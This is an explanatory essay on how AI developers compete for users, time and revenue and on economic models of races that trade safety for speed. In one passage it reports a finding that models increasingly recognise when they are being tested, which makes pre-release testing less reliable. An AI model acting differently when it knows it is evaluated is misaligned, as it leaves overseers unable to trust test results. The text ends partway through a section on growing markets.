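# How AI developers compete for users and attention, and what that does to speed and safety

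## What AI developers compete for, and the terms the models use

General-purpose AI systems can perform a wide variety of tasks, from drafting letters to writing software. A small number of companies develop the leading ones, and most people use them through chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. These companies compete for users, for the hours those users spend, and for money from households, businesses and advertisers. Competition often gives buyers better and cheaper products, but it may also give a developer reason to release a system before testing it properly. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), which Askell, Brundage and Hadfield wrote while working at OpenAI, makes this argument for cases where being early brings at least a moderate advantage. They thought a race to cut safety was less likely where being early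 brings little or no advantage.

Economists have several models of how rivals behave. The models give different results when applied to AI, largely because they are based on different assumptions about what the rivals are competing for.

### What developers compete for, and how analysts count it

The pool is the total of users, user time or revenue that developers compete for in a given period. A developer can lead in one pool and trail in another. *Three Bets on AI's Future* (2026), by the consultancy Charles River Associates, uses app-store data up to December 2025 to show that Claude had about one twenty-fifth of Gemini's mobile audience but 61 per cent more mobile revenue. Google may accept this, since an assistant that keeps people using its other products can make money through them.

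Companies usually publish active users, meaning people who open a product at least once in a day, a week or a month, and the figure depends on which period they choose. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) gives ChatGPT 700 million weekly users in July 2025, while Google's chief executive announced 750 million monthly users for Gemini (Fortune, 2026). These figures aren't directly comparable, because a weekly count leaves out people who used the product that month but not that week. Data also differ in which customers they cover. The messages analysed in *How People Use ChatGPT* come from ChatGPT's consumer plans and exclude its business and education customers.

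Outsiders have to estimate user numbers. Sensor Tower, a market-data company, bases its estimates on a consumer panel, which it says in Muppidi's *ChatGPT Nears 900 Million Weekly Active Users But Gemini is Catching Up* has 5 million people worldwide. If someone uses Claude both on a phone and in a browser, a simple total counts them twice. Sensor Tower's True Audience measure removes this duplication. Website visits are an even looser measure of user numbers, because one person can make dozens of visits in a month.

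Developers also compete for users' time. Sensor Tower (2026) projected that people worldwide would spend 36 billion hours on generative AI apps in the first half of 2026. *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026) reported about 215 minutes per user per month for ChatGPT, 120 for Claude and 100 for Gemini. Time spent is an awkward measure of success, because an assistant that settles a question in one reply takes up fewer minutes than one that needs five replies.

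To measure subscriptions, analysts mostly rely on app store purchases, which they divide by active users to get average revenue per user. This leaves out subscriptions bought on the web. Many business customers instead pay for each use, measured in tokens, the chunks of text that a model processes. A token is very roughly three-quarters of a word. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* reports that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses paying this way.

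The prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026, ahead of its first public sale of shares, gives several measures of such spending. One is the number of large customers. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months. That count doesn't show how unevenly revenue is spread, since the five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of it in the first nine months of 2026. Another measure is net revenue retention, the current spending of a fixed group of customers divided by the same group's spending a year earlier. Anthropic put it at about 900 per cent. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) explains that a group that spent $100 a year earlier now spends roughly $900, after allowing for customers who cut back or left.

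Run-rate revenue, the term that needs the most care, usually means recent revenue scaled up to a full year, though *Anthropic's S-1*, by Augment, notes that companies define it differently and some use bookings instead. Anthropic announced in May 2026 that its run rate had passed $47 billion. Its actual revenue for the first half of that year was $16.29 billion, or about $33 billion annualized. Much of the gap may reflect fast growth during those six months.

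Advertising is the newest source of revenue for chat assistants. Advertisers and analysts count impressions, the number of times an advertisement is shown, or the share of users who see any advertisements. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026, and by May about 17 per cent of its daily users had seen one, according to a Sensor Tower estimate in The Indian Express' *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (2026). Revenue depends on how many advertisements the developer can show and what advertisers pay for each, so the developer can earn more when users spend more time in the product. Under a flat monthly subscription, extra use does not necessarily bring in more money, and heavy use may cost the developer more in computing power than it brings in.

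### Shares and user counts

Suppose the leading firm in a market has 60 of the 100 users, and a year later it has 70 of 140.

| | Users before | Users after | Change in users | Share before | Share after | Change in share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 60 | 70 | +10 | 60% | 50% | −10 points |
| Rivals | 40 | 70 | +30 | 40% | 50% | +10 points |
| Total | 100 | 140 | +40 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

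The leader gained users but lost share. If a firm has *n* of the market's *N* users, its share is *n*/*N*. All the shares together always add up to 1, so the changes in share must add up to 0. That makes competition for share zero-sum, meaning that whatever one developer gains, the others lose. The changes in user counts add up to the change in *N*, so competition for users is zero-sum only if the total stays the same. The leader would have needed 84 users to keep its 60 per cent, and it had 70. It is still better off than before if each user brings in a steady sum, but perhaps not if investors or business partners care mainly about rank. The same thing happened to ChatGPT between December 2025 and May 2026, when its users rose while its share fell, according to Business Standard's *ChatGPT market share slips below 50% as Gemini, Claude gain ground*.

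Economists split a firm's gain into two parts. Business stealing is the part that comes out of rivals' users or revenue, as when a subscriber cancels ChatGPT and subscribes to Claude. Market expansion is the part that comes from new users or new uses, as when a shop owner who has never tried an assistant starts writing advertisements with one. The totals in the table don't show how much of each occurred. The leader and its rivals would end at 70 and 70 if nobody switched, 10 newcomers chose the leader, and 30 chose its rivals. They would end at the same totals if 25 newcomers chose the leader, 15 chose its rivals, and 15 of the leader's original users switched to rivals. The leader has much more to fear in the second case. Only data that follow the same people over time can distinguish the two cases.

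Multi-homing, which means using several providers at once, also makes users harder to count. A programmer might use Claude for code and ChatGPT for everything else. If 30 people in the invented market use both the leader and a rival, the market's 140 users are only 110 people, and a rival can gain one of the leader's users without the leader losing anyone. Published shares tend to hide this overlap. The shares that Business Standard lists for eight assistants in May 2026 add up to just under 100 per cent. Shares of distinct people would add up to well over 100 per cent if many people used two assistants, so the list seems to count a person with two assistants twice. Providers compete more directly for time, because an hour spent with one assistant is usually not spent with another.

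A switching cost is what a user loses in time, money or stored data by changing provider. For example, someone whose assistant has saved a year of preferences must explain them all again to a new one. Differentiation means differences between products that lead users to disagree about which is best. A developer may prefer Claude for its code, while a commuter prefers Gemini because it is already on the phone. Business Standard's *AI Assistant Market* reports a similar pattern, with Claude's audience leaning towards professional and technical work and about 81 per cent of Gemini's users on devices that run Android, Google's operating system. Strong differentiation makes it harder for rivals to win users because those users prefer the product they have, and high switching costs can keep users even if they come to prefer a rival.

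### What competition can change

An externality is a harm or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. Askell and colleagues give the example of a car with faulty brakes, which endangers pedestrians as well as the driver who bought it. Similarly, an AI assistant that helps a criminal break into a hospital's computers harms patients who never chose to use the assistant. Buyers have little reason to pay to protect strangers, so a developer that does exactly what its buyers want will still spend too little on that protection.

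An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no developer gains by changing its own choice alone. For example, two developers might each test a new model for one month. Both would prefer that both test for three months, but either one would lose users to the other if it alone tested longer, so both stay at one. A race to the bottom is an equilibrium in which all developers release earlier or spend less on safety than they would jointly choose, and it can happen even if none of them is reckless. Askell and colleagues describe this as a collective action problem because they think many AI companies would prefer risk levels closer to what is best for society. In their view, companies could ease the problem by trusting each other and cooperating.

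Competition can affect three of a developer's decisions: when to release, how much effort to put into safety, and what kind of product to build. Safety effort is the money, staff, computing power and time spent on finding and reducing harm before and after release. The product decision includes what the product will refuse to do and whether it encourages long sessions. A claim that competition "hurts safety" is hard to test until someone specifies which decision it affects. Askell and colleagues give examples of product decisions with commercial drawbacks: a speed limit makes a self-driving car safer but less attractive, and a company that declines to build a certain kind of facial recognition gives up the revenue.

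Release timing and safety effort can change separately. A developer with more testers might release earlier and test just as much. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes several companies that released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards, after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The report also finds that most risk management remains voluntary, which leaves these decisions largely to developers, and that reliable testing before release has become harder, partly because models more often recognise when they are being tested. If the same assurance now takes more work, a rival close behind makes that extra work harder to take on.

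### Four views, and where they part

On the prize-race view, the first developer to reach some decisive goal takes all or most of the reward, so current users matter mainly because they fund the attempt. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), reads something close to this in Anthropic's prospectus. On his reading, the company's central plan is AI that improves AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals without it. On the share-contest view, developers divide the reward according to their relative effort, speed or quality, and each works hard to protect its share from rivals working just as hard to take it. The attention view holds that competition for users' time affects how the product behaves more than when it is released. On the differentiation view, developers can escape much of this pressure by serving different needs, and safety may be one of the ways they differ.

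Much of the disagreement depends on whether the market is fixed in size. If it is, a developer can grow only by taking customers from its rivals, which is called business stealing. If the market is growing, a developer and its rivals can all prosper, although they may still fight over each new customer, especially if new customers tend to stay with the developer they start with. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus* reports that Anthropic in effect sized its market at $40 trillion, its estimate of the value of the world's knowledge work in 2025. That figure measures the work AI might one day do rather than what customers will pay for AI, and a company selling shares has an incentive to define its market broadly.

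A first-mover advantage is the extra share of users that an early entrant keeps after a rival with an equal product arrives. Askell and colleagues list possible sources of this advantage, including patents, secrecy, switching costs and early access to scarce hardware, data and staff. They also list benefits of coming later, such as learning from the front-runner's research and knowing more about the market and the rules, and cite work arguing that these often outweigh the advantages of being first. Developers might also race perpetually, with no end point, just to stay ahead. In that case, the pressure is strongest when the gap between them is small, and a leader well in front has less reason to trade safety for speed.

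In ordinary markets, buyers punish unsafe products by paying less or going elsewhere, and sellers also face lawsuits, lost reputation and regulation. But buyers can only respond to dangers they know about. Airline passengers cannot inspect flight software, and Askell and colleagues expect most users of complex AI systems to be equally unable to judge the risks. Even a perfectly informed buyer might ignore harm to third parties.

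Developers may also not respond as the models predict. Askell and colleagues often assume that companies seek only profit. They say they do not believe this, but use the assumption to study a bad case, and they warn that treating companies this way can help make it true. Anthropic's prospectus provides some evidence for and against the models. The Indian Express reported from it that the company had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, which a simple model of a race would not predict. Mowshowitz read it as showing that the company will not slow down alone and wants the rest of the industry to move too, which is roughly how a developer in a collective action problem would behave.

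## The case that developers race for a single prize

Economists studied races for a single prize long before anyone applied the idea to AI. In a patent race, several firms work on the same invention, and the first to finish gets the patent while the others get nothing. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, trace their model of AI development to this work. Around 1980, Loury, Lee and Wilde, and Dasgupta and Stiglitz studied how market structure affects the speed of research, using models in which each firm makes one investment decision. Later economists let firms watch each other's progress and respond, so that a firm could leapfrog its rival or get discouraged after falling behind. The worst outcome for a firm in these models was losing the race, whereas the AI models add a disaster that harms every competitor, whoever causes it.

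### Capability, safety and enmity

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents an early model of this kind. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *µ*, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

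A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival succeeds, it gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The maximum capability *µ* determines how much skipping safety precautions improves a team's chance of winning. If *µ* is 10, two teams will typically differ in capability by more than three points, and dropping every precaution gains a team only one point. If *µ* is 1, that one point can easily decide the race.

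Suppose two teams compete with *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, and neither knows either team's capability. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and expects a payoff of 0.50. If one team cuts its safety to 0.8, it wins 68 per cent of the time and succeeds in 80 per cent of those cases, so its expected payoff rises to 0.544. The other team's expected payoff falls to 0.32, which gives it a reason to cut safety too.

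Both teams stop cutting safety when they reach 0.5. Each then wins half the time and succeeds in half of those cases, so its expected payoff is 0.25. If one team alone went down to 0.4, its expected payoff would fall to 0.238, and if it alone went back up to 0.6, its payoff would fall to 0.243, so neither gains by moving. Each team's expected payoff is half what it would be if both chose complete safety, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent.

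The same balance applies to any number of teams, *n*. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by *µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also makes the team's own AI more dangerous, but this matters only if the team was going to win anyway, which has a probability of 1/*n*. Setting the expected gain equal to the expected loss gives *s* = *µ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

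Extra teams increase the danger. With five teams, each has a one-in-five chance of winning, so it has less to lose by making its own project riskier, but a small cut in safety improves its chances as much as it would with fewer teams. The table shows the results of Armstrong and colleagues' formulas for several cases with *µ* = 1.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
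|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 67% | 56% | 83% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% | 83% | 67% |

*Chance of disaster*

In every column, the danger is lowest when teams know nobody's capability, not even their own. A team that knows it is weak will cut safety to make up for it. If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but it has to cut safety enough to deter the runner-up, and it cuts most when the runner-up is close. Still, the table shows that publishing everyone's capability is as safe as leaving each team to know only its own at *e* = 1, and safer at *e* = 0.5. Armstrong and colleagues wrote in 2013 that real AI developers may be close to the top row, because they know what resources they have but not how hard the problem is. Developers today, however, can compare their models with rivals'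 on public tests.

More teams can also make a race safer. If teams know only their own capability, *µ* is 5 and *e* is 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3 per cent with two teams and about 1.3 per cent with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

The 0 per cent in the table is for two moderately hostile teams that know nothing about their capabilities. They choose complete safety, so in this model a race doesn't always lead to cut corners. The result depends on *e*, which measures how much a team loses when someone else wins, because teams have little reason to race if that loss is small.

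### Dividing resources between speed and safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that want to be first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at or above human level. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of getting there first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but delays arrival.

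Suppose an industry has 100 units of computing power and staff. If one firm controls all of them, using them for speed only makes AGI arrive sooner. If four firms have 25 units each, each unit a firm uses for speed also improves its chance of beating the other three. Each firm therefore moves some units from safety to speed, so the same 100 units produce AGI sooner and with a higher risk of catastrophe when it arrives.

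In this model, a firm that achieves AGI can expect to be better off if the number of firms is below a critical market size. Above that size, achieving AGI has a negative expected value, but firms still race for it.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the firm that achieves it safely, and every firm loses 150 in a catastrophe. With few firms, the chance of catastrophe might be 30 per cent, so the expected value of achieving AGI is 70 − 45 = 25. With more firms cutting safety, the chance might rise to 45 per cent, and the expected value falls to 55 − 67.5 = −12.5. But a firm that lets a rival get there first expects −67.5, because it faces the same risk of catastrophe with no chance of the prize. Every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, but none can prevent it alone. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda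 likewise explains that a catastrophe affects a firm whether or not it takes part, so it might as well try to win. Her co-author Bueno de Mesquita thinks this may also explain why some AI companies ask for regulation while spending billions on development.

In this model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI safer if the market is below the critical size, but more dangerous if the market is above it. One explanation is that a firm in a market below the critical size expects something good if it succeeds, so it has reason to spend part of the extra money on protecting that outcome. In a larger market, a firm races mainly because its rivals do. When those rivals also get more resources, the threat from them comes sooner, and the firm puts its own extra money into speed. Limits on computing power could therefore reduce safety in a market with very few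 developers and improve it in a crowded one.

The effect of adding firms depends heavily on how the danger works. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models players who each choose how far to push an unsafe activity, with disaster for everyone if they pass an unknown threshold. Adding a second competitor creates the danger, but further competitors make the players less reckless, presumably because each has a smaller chance of winning to weigh against its own survival. Polborn is an author of both papers, which have opposite implications for whether a fifth or sixth developer makes things worse.

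### When two firms can pace themselves

These models assume that a firm invests in safety only once. In practice, safety research continues while companies build more capable systems, and a developer might wait for that research to catch up. Fudenberg and Koh ask when profit-seeking firms would wait without government intervention.

Two firms each choose a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, *g*, which is slower than racing. The level it has reached is the safety threshold, and there is no risk while the more capable firm stays at or below it. Once that firm passes the threshold, a disaster can happen at any moment, and the risk usually grows as the firm moves further past it. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

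In this model, competition has no endpoint, and the firms earn profits throughout instead of competing for one prize. Each firm's profit grows at rate *α* as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate *β* as its rival's rises. Because *α* is larger than *β*, both gain when they advance together. As in a race for a single prize, each firm is tempted to get ahead of its rival at a shared risk.

Whether the firms race or pace depends on the effective hazard, the steady level of risk that would hurt a racing firm as much as the changing risk it actually faces. If the effective hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms can't sustain permanent pacing when each responds only to the current state of the race. If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing isn't. Between these cutoffs, pacing and constant racing are both equilibria.

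In one of their numerical examples, *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, which gives cutoffs of 0.5 and 1. These are rates per unit of the model's time, which doesn't correspond to years.

- If the effective hazard is 0.3, a firm that races from the threshold does better than it would if both paced, whatever its rival does. An agreement to pace would break down.
- At 0.9, with the discount rate in the example, pacing together is worth 0.40 per unit of a firm's starting profit and racing together about 0.345. Both firms prefer to pace. But if one firm expects the other to race regardless, slowing down only gives it a short period of safety and costs it the lead. In the example, a leader that tries this gets 0.3396 instead of 0.3448.
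- At 1.2, a leader gains from slowing for a while even against a rival that never slows, so constant racing is no longer an equilibrium.

In the middle case, a firm wants to pace if its rival will pace too, so the outcome can depend on what the firms expect of each other. This differs from the usual picture of an AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Faster safety research, higher risk and more patient firms all make pacing easier to sustain.

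The pacing strategy, however, requires the leader to slow down or pause while the firm behind it races to catch up. A leader far above the threshold won't do this, because the wait would be long and the danger would continue during the pause.

Secrecy also makes pacing harder. Companies use new models internally before releasing them, so a rival may learn of a breakthrough late. In a version of the model that includes this delay, a firm can race secretly and build a lead before the other firm responds. When risk is capped and lies between the cutoffs, pacing works only if the delay is short enough. Above the upper cutoff, the danger alone is enough to sustain pacing however long the delay, although firms may still race.

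In Fudenberg and Koh's basic model, firms care about a disaster only because it would end their profits. Firms that also cared about the public would find pacing easier. The model also assumes that every firm can see exactly where the safety threshold is. Real developers often disagree about how dangerous an AI system is, and each could believe that it is still below the threshold, which would make pacing harder.

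### How much of the pressure comes from the contest

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate the reasons a developer might hurry. In his model, three labs each choose how much of their computing power to put into making AI more capable. The model covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Labs that arrive earlier are more likely to win a commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three.

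Gan measures the pressure to race by what he calls a hurdle: how much one more month of delay must reduce the danger before a lab will accept it. He measures danger as cumulative hazard, the monthly risks added up over the whole period. For racing labs the hurdle is 8.3 per cent a month, made up of three parts:

- Discounting adds 0.25. Money now is worth more than money later, so every month of delay costs something.
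- The shared hazard adds 0.50. Each lab counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates, because the other two labs bear the rest.
- The contest adds 7.5. A month's head start improves a lab's chance of taking the prize from the others.

If a rule set one speed for all three labs, only the 0.25 would remain. One of them would still win the prize, so the labs as a group would gain nothing from rushing towards it, which makes the contest part pure business stealing, as defined earlier.

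| | Share of computing power for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each lab counts all the danger it creates, contest remains | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| No contest, each lab counts a third of the danger | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

*Results from Gan; the 37 months follow from his formula for arrival dates*

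Removing the contest first cuts the risk from 75 to 12 per cent, which is 91 per cent of the improvement that a common rule would bring. But if the labs first have to count all the danger they create, the risk falls to 33 per cent, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39 per cent of the improvement. The average over the two orders is about 65 per cent. The order matters because the two effects multiply. A lab that ignores two-thirds of the danger gives three times as much weight to everything it gains from speed, including better odds of winning the prize.

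These figures describe a scenario, not real labs. The 18 months, the 75 per cent and the number of labs come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and rest on its judgement. Gan also assumed that racing labs put half their computing power into research, then chose the strength of contest that would make them do so. The 7.5 is therefore the remainder after the other two parts. It shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain racing that fast, if the rest of the scenario is right. With a contest half as strong, the period lasts about 29 months and the chance of catastrophe is 49 per cent. If the catastrophe risk at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, the contest's average share of the improvement falls from 65 to 44 per cent.

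The extremely low research share under a common rule is also somewhat suspect, because Gan leaves out the revenue that labs earn from customers along the way and the benefits that AI brings to everyone else. A real industry body or government would have more reason to continue the research.

Still, Gan needs only a fairly mild contest. A lab that arrives a year before two rivals that are level with each other has a 55 per cent chance of winning the prize, compared with one-third if all three arrive together. So if the prize is large, the pressure to race can be strong even if the first developer often fails to win.

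If one developer slows down alone, its rivals may slow down too or speed up. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that rivals should also slow down if one firm can convincingly commit to caution. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down if the prize is large compared with what each lab keeps anyway, and by speeding up if the prize is comparatively small. His main scenario is exactly on the boundary between these two cases. He concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed achieves little unless it binds every lab.

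Better safety work does not fully solve the problem either. In Gan's model, raising every lab's safety spending from 5 to 25 per cent of its computing power lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 54 per cent. The chance would fall further if the labs didn't respond by racing faster. Gan makes the same point about the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed.

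### Whether a shared catastrophe cancels out

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) argues that companies would keep racing however bad the possible disaster. It models two players deciding when to deploy AGI, and claims that the size of a catastrophe doesn't affect their decision if it hits both of them equally.

Suppose the winning developer gets *V*, the losing developer gets *S*, and each loses *D* in a catastrophe, which has probability *p*.

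- If I deploy first, I expect (1 − *p*)*V* − *pD*.
- If my rival deploys first, I expect (1 − *p*)*S* − *pD*.
- The difference is (1 − *p*)(*V* − *S*).

The loss *D* has disappeared, so going first is better whenever the winner gets more than the loser, even if *D* is the end of civilisation. Tan calls the cases where players deploy despite expecting a net loss once risk is included the "suicide region". A bigger catastrophe enlarges this region because it makes more deployments harmful without stopping any of them.

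But the three lines cover only the cases where I go first or my rival does, and leave out the case where we both wait. Suppose the winner gets 100 and the loser nothing, and deploying now carries a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe. If both wait for more safety research, the risk falls to 5 per cent and each has an equal chance of winning later.

If my rival is certain to deploy now, Tan is right, because going first is better by 80 however large *D* is. If there is only a 50 per cent chance that my rival deploys while I wait, deploying is worth 80 − 0.2*D* and waiting is worth 23.75 − 0.125*D*. Waiting is then better if *D*, my loss from the catastrophe, is more than 750, or seven and a half times the prize. If the chance that my rival deploys is 90 per cent, *D* has to be about fifty times the prize for waiting to be better.

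The size of the catastrophe therefore matters as long as waiting lowers the risk and the rival might wait too. It seems likely that waiting lowers the risk, and Tan himself finds that the harm from premature deployment shrinks as safety research nears completion. The disagreement is mostly about whether the rival might wait. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that the other side will keep accelerating whatever happens. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm can see its rival slow down and can respond, and a greater danger leads firms to pace themselves.

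Tan uses the same assumption to answer a study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon for RAND, an American research organisation. According to a summary in Homeland Security News Wire, *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), the study found that the United States and China could cooperate if both came to believe that the risks of accelerating outweigh the benefits of being first, and if each had ways to verify what the other was doing. Tan replies that the study's model covers the choice before a race begins. The distinction is fair, but a race that has started can still slow down if each side can check on the other. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) also finds that shared existential risk could make cooperation between the two countries possible, although the prospect of new weapons and pre-emptive strikes works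 against it.

The cancellation also requires both players to be equally dangerous. Suppose my system has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and my rival's has a 20 per cent chance. If my rival will certainly deploy unless I do so first, *D* matters again, and the worse the catastrophe would be, the more reason I have to deploy my safer system first. A developer that believes it is more careful than everyone else can use this argument to justify racing, but if several developers believe this about themselves, at most one of them can be right.

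Tan proposes two remedies based on the three lines. The first is legal liability that falls only on the developer that deploys, which would not cancel out because the loser doesn't pay it. He calculates that this liability would have to reach 2*D*, the combined loss of both players, to close the suicide region. No company could pay that after a global catastrophe, and there might be no court to collect it, so liability would have to work by deterring developers in advance. The second remedy is for the winner to share the prize, which raises *S* and gives developers less reason to race.

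### What kind of prize the argument needs

All of these models depend on how much better it is to win than to come second. Armstrong and colleagues call this difference "enmity", Gan models it as a commercial prize worth half the industry's final value, and Tan sets the loser's payoff close to zero. If the difference is small, the pressure to race mostly goes away.

A developer's incentive to race for AGI depends on how much more it would earn by finishing first than by finishing second. Suppose that AGI will produce profits of $100 billion a year. If the first developer can shut everyone else out for good, its position is worth about $1 trillion at a discount rate of 10 per cent, and its rivals get nothing. If a rival catches up after six months and the two then share the profits equally, being first is worth only the extra $50 billion that the leader earned during those six months. AGI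 is equally valuable in both cases, but the incentive to be first is twenty times as large when the winner can keep rivals out.

That difference can determine whether a developer puts the race ahead of its customers. Suppose a company with Anthropic's annualized revenue of about $33 billion could raise its chance of being first by five percentage points by moving computing power from customers to research, but would lose a tenth of a year's sales, or about $3.3 billion. If being first brings a permanent monopoly, the better odds are worth $50 billion, and the company should make the move. If it brings a six-month lead, they are worth $2.5 billion, and the company should keep the computing power for its customers.

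Some critics doubt that the prize is as good as developers think. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that people may overestimate the benefits of racing, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. But if a developer's managers and investors believe that the first company to AGI will keep the market, they will accept the same risks whether or not they are right. They still need money to get there, and most developers have to get some of it from customers who can leave.

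## The case that developers fight over shares of a fixed market

Developers can face pressure to cut safety work even if none expects to win the whole market. In a fixed market, they may all spend heavily just to keep the shares they started with, and may take some of that money from safety work.

In 1980, the economist Gordon Tullock described this kind of contest as a lottery. Each player buys tickets, and its chance of winning is its share of all tickets sold. Chung (1996) explains in *Rent-Seeking Contest When the Prize Increases with Aggregate Efforts* that the organiser keeps the ticket money, so the prize stays the same however much the players spend. Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, applies similar models to lawsuits, lobbying and election advertising.

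The same formula works if the players divide the prize instead of holding a lottery for it. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, notes that a player's success can mean either its probability of victory or the proportion of the prize it wins. To a developer that cares only about its average profit, half of a market is worth as much as a 50 per cent chance of the whole market. Splitting the reward therefore doesn't make developers compete any less. How hard they compete depends on how much their effort affects their results.

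### What firms spend to keep their shares

Suppose *n* firms compete for a market worth *V*. A firm that spends *x* gets a share *x*/*X* of it, where *X* is the firms' total spending, so its profit is *Vx*/*X* − *x*.

Spending one more unit raises the firm's share by its rivals' total spending divided by *X*². The firm keeps spending until the last unit brings in one unit of revenue. If all *n* firms are alike, each spends *x*, so *X* = *nx* and a firm's rivals together spend (*n* − 1)*x*. Setting the extra revenue equal to 1 then gives *x* = *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*².

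If the pool is 100, two firms spend 25 each. Each gets half the pool and makes a profit of 25. If both spent only 10, they would still split the pool equally and make 40 each. But either firm could then raise its spending to about 22 and make about 47, while its rival's profit fell to about 22. Both firms would earn more if they both spent less, but either would earn less if it cut back alone.

With five firms, each spends 16, so the industry spends 80 instead of 50. Each firm makes a profit of only 4. As the number of firms grows, their combined spending approaches the value of the whole pool.

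Now suppose the effort comes out of safety. Each of the two firms has 60 units of staff and computing power working on safety and can move some of them to winning users. If each unit of safety work saves the firm one unit in lawsuits, outages and lost reputation, moving it costs the firm the same as spending money. Each firm then moves 25 units and leaves 35 on safety. Together they lose 50 units of safety work, and each still has half the users.

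If half the benefit of safety work goes to people outside the firm, the firm loses only half a unit for every unit it moves away from safety. By Corchón's general formula, which allows for the cost of effort, it then moves 50 units instead of 25 and leaves only 10 on safety. Making the firm pay for harm to outsiders would bring the cut back down to 25 units, but the firm would still make that cut because it would gain by taking users from its rival.

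With five firms instead of two and the original costs, each firm moves 16 units rather than 25, but the industry total rises from 50 to 80. The total probably matters more if an accident at any one firm could harm everyone, and in that case five firms are more dangerous than two. If each product mainly endangers its own users, those users may be safer with five firms. In Gan's prize race, by contrast, each lab raises the share of its computing power that it puts into research from 11 to 50 per cent when a third lab joins.

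Competition doesn't always reduce safety. A firm can, for instance, raise money to hire salespeople without cutting its safety staff. That may waste its investors' money, but it doesn't make its products more dangerous. The argument that competition reduces safety applies best to resources that a developer can't quickly buy more of, such as experienced researchers, computing power and time before a release.

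### When the fight is less intense

The example assumes that a firm with 60 per cent of the effort gets 60 per cent of the pool. Users may respond less to effort if switching costs are high or the products are strongly differentiated. Corchón models this by raising each firm's effort to a power before calculating its share. If the power is one-half, a firm that puts in four times as much effort as its rival gets only twice its share. Two firms competing for a pool of 100 would then spend 12.5 each, half what they would spend if shares were proportional to effort, and each would make a profit of 37.5.

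Firms also spend less when they are unequal. Suppose one of two firms has to spend twice as much as the other to achieve the same effect on users. In Corchón's model, each spends about 22, and the more efficient firm gets two-thirds of the pool. Their combined spending is about 44, compared with 50 when they are equally efficient. A third firm would stay out if it had to spend at least twice as much as either of two equally efficient leaders for the same effect. On this view, a newcomer intensifies competition most when it is nearly as efficient as the existing firms.

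Tullock's formula probably exaggerates how much a firm loses when it stops competing. The firm's share drops to zero if its rival spends anything, although a real company would usually keep some loyal customers for a while. Hirshleifer also studied a version in which shares depend on the difference between the firms' efforts instead of the ratio. In that version, a firm that spends nothing keeps part of the pool, so it has more room to slow down.

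### What happens if the market grows

The market for AI grows, unlike the fixed market in the basic contest, and developers' own work may be one reason. This would be like the lottery's organiser adding part of the ticket money to the prize.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the pool is *V* = 100 + *gX*, where *X* is the firms' total effort and each unit of effort adds *g* to the pool, with no diminishing returns. The firms are identical and choose their effort once, at the same time. The effort that wins users also makes the market grow. *g* is below 1, because otherwise the firms would gain by increasing their effort without limit.

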